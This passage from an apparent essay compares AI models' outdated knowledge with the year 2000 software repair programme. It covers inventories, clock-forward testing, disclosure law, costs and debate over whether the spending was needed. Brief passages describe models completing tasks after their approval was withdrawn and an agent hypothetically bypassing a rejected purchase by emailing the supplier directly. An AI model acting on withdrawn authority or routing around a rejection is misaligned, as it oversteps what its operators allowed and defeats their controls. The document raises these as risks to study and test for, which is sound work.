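Small risks add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of using an expired fact unnoticed, the chance of at least one such error in 50 independent steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. But an agent's steps aren't independent, because it reads its own records. After an agent places ten orders with Northway, its purchase history makes Northway look like the usual supplier, which could lead it to order there again. This feedback is plausible, but the memory tests above measure single decisions or answers, not months of work.

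Two studies provide direct evidence that models can act on outdated instructions and permissions. In Nakayashiki's study, models kept following a restriction that had been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that five models mostly completed tasks whose approval had been withdrawn if nothing alerted them to the change. Both studies used constructed tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in companies.

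The evidence on retired interfaces comes from short programming jobs, such as those in which agents specified outdated GitHub components in every run. An error message usually makes such a failure obvious, but an agent working alone may look for a way around the error. For example, if the purchasing software rejects its order, the workshop's agent might email the order straight to Northway, though this is speculation.

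Many agents may also share one model and therefore its errors. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of accepting a wrong tax rate. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts it only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three use a model whose training data predates the new rate, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the vote adds almost no protection. The same applies to an agent that coordinates a thousand copies of itself.

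Using different models may not solve this, since the ten models that chose library versions from memory tended to choose the same ones. This is good evidence that different models can make the same errors, though the models answered separately and were not working together as agents.

Outdated output could also become training data for later models. Google DeepMind's experiments with date disbelief showed that one model's answers can pass on a false assumption about the date to another. The evidence that outdated ordinary facts spread this way is indirect. Old copies of web pages already make models' knowledge older than their cutoffs suggest, and agents could add many more outdated pages. If the workshop's agent publishes a buyers' guide in May 2027 with the outdated 20% tax rate, a developer who sorts pages by date will count the guide as new text.

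## What the year 2000 repair programme offers for models

An organisation that relies on several models has to find out where each one depends on dates, decide what to fix first and check that the fixes work. Governments and companies had to do the same with their ordinary software before 2000, and some of their methods also suit models.

### Inventory, ranking and repair

*Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) is a guide from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. It divides the repair work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. GAO thought the problem was difficult because of its size rather than its technical complexity. An agency could have hundreds of programs, each with up to millions of lines of code.

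Assessment began with an inventory. For each system, an agency recorded what work it supported, who owned it, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether the source code needed to repair it still existed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that many firms and agencies found their inventories inaccurate or missing. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls addressing 60 IT directors from one large British group. None was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors, typically because programmers had kept undocumented changes in their own folders and then left.

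Agencies then ranked their systems by how much harm a failure would do and when they expected it. They had to repair or replace some systems, while marginal ones could wait. Programmers also wrote *bridges*, small programs that converted dates passing between a repaired system and one that still used the old format.

GAO expected testing to take more than a year and over half of the budget. In a four-step method from IBM, testers checked one program, then several related programs together, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. Even so, GAO estimated that formal testing finds only 80% to 90% of software errors, and that the rest appear once the software is in use.

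GAO also suggested independent checks by an agency's quality staff and internal auditors. In business, outside auditors supplied much of the pressure. Thomas reports that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve the accounts as usual without assurance that critical systems would keep working.

Every critical system also needed a contingency plan, such as a manual procedure or a contract with an outside firm. IT Law Wiki's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* lists testing as one of the four phases in GAO's separate guide to these plans, so GAO expected agencies to test the plans as well as the repairs.

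The share of critical federal systems ready for the year 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). But a repaired system could still receive wrong dates from outside. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

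### Setting the clock forward

The most direct test was to set a computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watch what happened at midnight. Thomas gives several examples. In mid-1997, Chrysler shut an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks, which were needed to calculate pay, failed. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operator set the computers to 1 January 2000. At the Millennium Dome, an exhibition hall in London, error messages scrolled off the screen before the testers could read them.

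Changing a computer's clock to test its programs had side effects. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) recommends tools that give a program a simulated date, because moving the real clock required careful coordination among testers and caused problems with software licences. GAO advised agencies to use a separate test facility with copies of their data, since a test could corrupt live records. Testers also had to change the dates in those copies, because otherwise every unpaid bill would look long overdue.

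A test covers only the code that runs during it, so HP's *Testing Your Code for Year 2000 Readiness* warns that testing can't replace examining the code. Testing could also be tedious. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which 83 used dates and about three had a fault.

Route Fifty's *Test of year 2000 puts administrators on the line* (1998) quotes an official who explained that each new version of a program had to be certified again, in case the changes had introduced a year 2000 fault.

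### The 1998 disclosure act

Companies could save each other work by sharing what they had found, but many feared that a customer would sue if a statement turned out to be wrong. Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998, less than fifteen months before the deadline. It limited a company's liability for its statements about the problem, but not its liability if its product failed.

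If a manufacturer wrongly told a factory that its pumps would work in 2000, the factory could win a case over that statement only by proving that it was important and that the manufacturer knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless about its accuracy. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a stricter standard than usual in American civil cases. The factory could still sue under its contract for the pumps.

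If a company published a written statement labelled as a year 2000 readiness disclosure, the act also generally barred opponents from using it in court to prove that its contents were true. The company could therefore warn customers about a fault without giving them evidence for a lawsuit. A judge could limit this protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.

The act let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise a boycott. It left regulators free to bring their own cases and did not protect advertising claims to consumers. It covered statements up to 14 July 2001.

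### What the work cost

Nobody knows the total cost, because organisations had no agreed way to calculate it. The table gives the main estimates for the United States and the world, as the Senate committee reports them.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
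| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Many organisations estimated repair costs by counting their lines of code and allowing a dollar for each. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and World Bank had set up, reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996, and that people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because automatic tools became very good at finding and fixing the code. An estimate that used the early price could therefore be far too high for work done late, such as $100 million for 100 million lines that cost $5 million to repair at five cents each.

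Some of the money also paid for computers and programs that organisations would have replaced a few years later anyway.

### Whether the spending was necessary

*The Y2K scare* (2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, argues that most of the money spent on year 2000 repairs was wasted. Italy's official year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and many small businesses and schools everywhere did nothing, yet they had few problems. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired in advance the few systems that must run continuously, and otherwise followed "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared.

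The comparison with Italy shows that a country could avoid disaster without checking everything. It is weaker evidence that repairs were unnecessary, because Italy did more than its late start suggests. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center calculations, based on IDC data, that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999 and the United States spent $195. The number of lines is a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. But these figures understate the gap in total spending, because they leave out earlier years, when Americans had been working on repairs and Italians mostly had not. If IDC's estimate of $134 billion for the whole American effort is right, the United States spent about $780 per line.

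Defenders of the programme also point to shared suppliers. Once a manufacturer had fixed a product for American customers, Italian customers could use the same fix. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants, and late starters had better tools and knew which kinds of equipment rarely failed. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited too. That is a good argument for one country spending less, but not for every country waiting, because somebody had to do the early work.

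The record of failures is incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some there. Many countries and organisations had set their clocks back, which postponed the fault, and others had switched to manual operation for the night. Underreporting could hide many small faults but is very unlikely to hide a national power failure.

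The defenders' best evidence is the faults that tests exposed. Without its test, Chrysler would probably have had a plant that nobody could enter on the first working day of 2000. But the test doesn't show that finding the fault early was cheaper than fixing it in January. Systems that warn American airports of dangerous winds failed at eight sites at the rollover, but all were working again in about two hours, so fixing them after they failed was enough in good weather.

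Repairing systems only after they fail works only if somebody notices the failure. In Sheffield, the wrong risk assessments for pregnant women went unnoticed for almost five months, and no later repair could undo the harm. Quiggin judges the problem largely by reported failures, which leaves a serious gap in the argument. Unnoticed failures also matter for models, since most expired facts cause no error message.

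Quiggin's second argument used a Gartner estimate that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. However, organisations had already repaired many of their critical systems by then. The argument supports doing less work in late 1999, but it is poor evidence about the value of the earlier repairs.

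Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) describes an argument by Stephen Horn, who chaired the House of Representatives subcommittee on the year 2000 problem, as independent proof that the federal money was well spent. Horn argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would not have allowed waste. Quiggin's account of incentives is a convincing reply. A manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit, while one who overspent could credit the repairs for the quiet New Year. Companies could therefore all have overspent for the same reason, so their similar spending is weak evidence that the federal money was well spent.

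Some fears were exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of *embedded chips*, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Thomas, who defends the programme, recalls that some suppliers, hoping to sell replacements, refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

Both sides wanted critical systems repaired and disagree mainly about other systems. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin concedes that the work looked like a success to programmers in large organisations with date-dependent systems, though it looked like a hoax to the owner of a small shop. One reader replied that programmers checking pathology laboratories' software had also found a file with room for only nine digits of Unix time. It would have failed on 9 September 2001, when the count reached one billion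 seconds.

National totals can't settle the dispute. Settling it would require comparing similar organisations that did and didn't make repairs, and counting their silent errors as well as their breakdowns. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of this kind, and Australia's official account of its programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was only 17 pages long.

### Programs and models compared

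The year 2000 problem had one main deadline. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury pointed out that firms could plan for it because everyone knew exactly when it would come, unlike most economic shocks. Some of a model's facts also have announced end dates, such as a tax rate set for one year or the old map of Vietnam, and an operator can put these dates in a calendar. But a chief executive can resign at any time, and a rough price has no end date.

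Automatic tools let programmers search code for two-digit years cheaply, but developers can't search a model's weights in this way. The difference is smaller for customers than for suppliers, because most sellers of ready-made software in the 1990s kept their code secret. GAO told agencies to test such products and read the warranties carefully, which is roughly what a company can do with a commercial model today. However, a software supplier in 1999 could read its own code, whereas a model's developer can't read the assumptions in its weights.

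Most date rollover bugs cause the same failure every time the program gets the same date and data, so one test of the right case exposes them. A Chrysler engineer who found that a door worked at one simulated midnight could be fairly sure that it would work at the next. A model is harder to test because its answer can change with the wording of the question. If a model gives an outdated answer to one wording in five, it has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of passing a test with ten randomly chosen wordings.

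Repairs are also harder to verify in a model. After widening a date field, a programmer could set the clock forward again and check the ages, deadlines and sorted lists that depended on the field. A model that gives the right year after a prompt change may still use the wrong verb tenses and outdated facts. The tester therefore has to check how it performs its tasks, including whether it rejects an expired insurance policy.

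### Which practices carry over

| Year 2000 practice | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of date-dependent uses | Whole | An operator can list uses without reading the weights |
| Clock-forward testing | In part | It tests how a model handles dates, but not what will be true in future |
| Expiry dates on deployments | Whole | An operator can set a review date for any model |
| Manual fallback | In part | Somebody has to notice the error first |
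| Disclosure | In part | Statements about a model go out of date |
| Searching the code for dates | Not at all | Weights contain no readable dates or rules |

An inventory for models would record each use, the model version, its measured cutoff, where the model gets today's date, and the laws, prices or software versions the answers depend on. It should also include stored notes and the documents the model searches. The operator can then rank the uses as GAO advised, by possible harm and by when something is next due to change. The tenants' association would put rental law near the top. A general chat assistant is harder to cover, because its operator can list subjects but not every question.

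*Clock-forward testing* of an agent requires the files, stored notes and software clock to match the future date in its prompt, such as 2028. Otherwise, the agent may notice the mismatch and treat the whole task as fictional. As in the 1990s, the test should run on a separate copy of the system so that the agent can't send real orders dated 2028. The test could expose a fixed date in a template, a wrong deadline calculation or date disbelief.

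GAO's list of tests also included moving time backward, which may be more useful for models. The right answers for past dates are known, so a tester can check whether the model applies the law of March 2017 to a case from that month. As in the fake date tests, the main difficulty is that a model may use what it learned about later events.

Repairs in the 1990s often had an expiry date that nobody wrote down. The Senate committee warned in February 2000 that software repaired by windowing might fail at its pivot year. An operator can avoid this by giving each model a date on which somebody must repeat the tests and then renew or replace it. For a model that answers tax questions, that might be the day before the new rates start. The date should trigger a review and a warning, not stop the model suddenly in the way that an expiry date apparently disabled card payments at New York's parking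 meters.

*Manual fallback* worked in January 2000 partly because staff knew when to expect trouble. When the computers at the Islamabad stock exchange gave the year as 1900, members recorded their trades by hand. The tenants' association could send questions about a newly changed law to a lawyer until the assistant passes its tests. If nobody has announced the change, the association would first have to find an error in its sample checks. Manual fallback also depends on keeping people who can do the work. A company's staff could look up tax rates themselves for a week, but the company could hardly replace a thousand coding agents with people overnight.

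A modern disclosure law could protect developers from liability when they publish measured cutoffs, failed date tests and known outdated answers. It would probably achieve less than the US year 2000 disclosure act of 1998, which was voluntary and addressed a fear of lawsuits. Many developers publish no cutoff, and there is no evidence that this fear is the reason. If it isn't, a requirement to publish would work better than protection from liability. Each statement would need to name the model version and the test date, because a new version can change the result, just as a software update could invalidate a year 2000 certificate.
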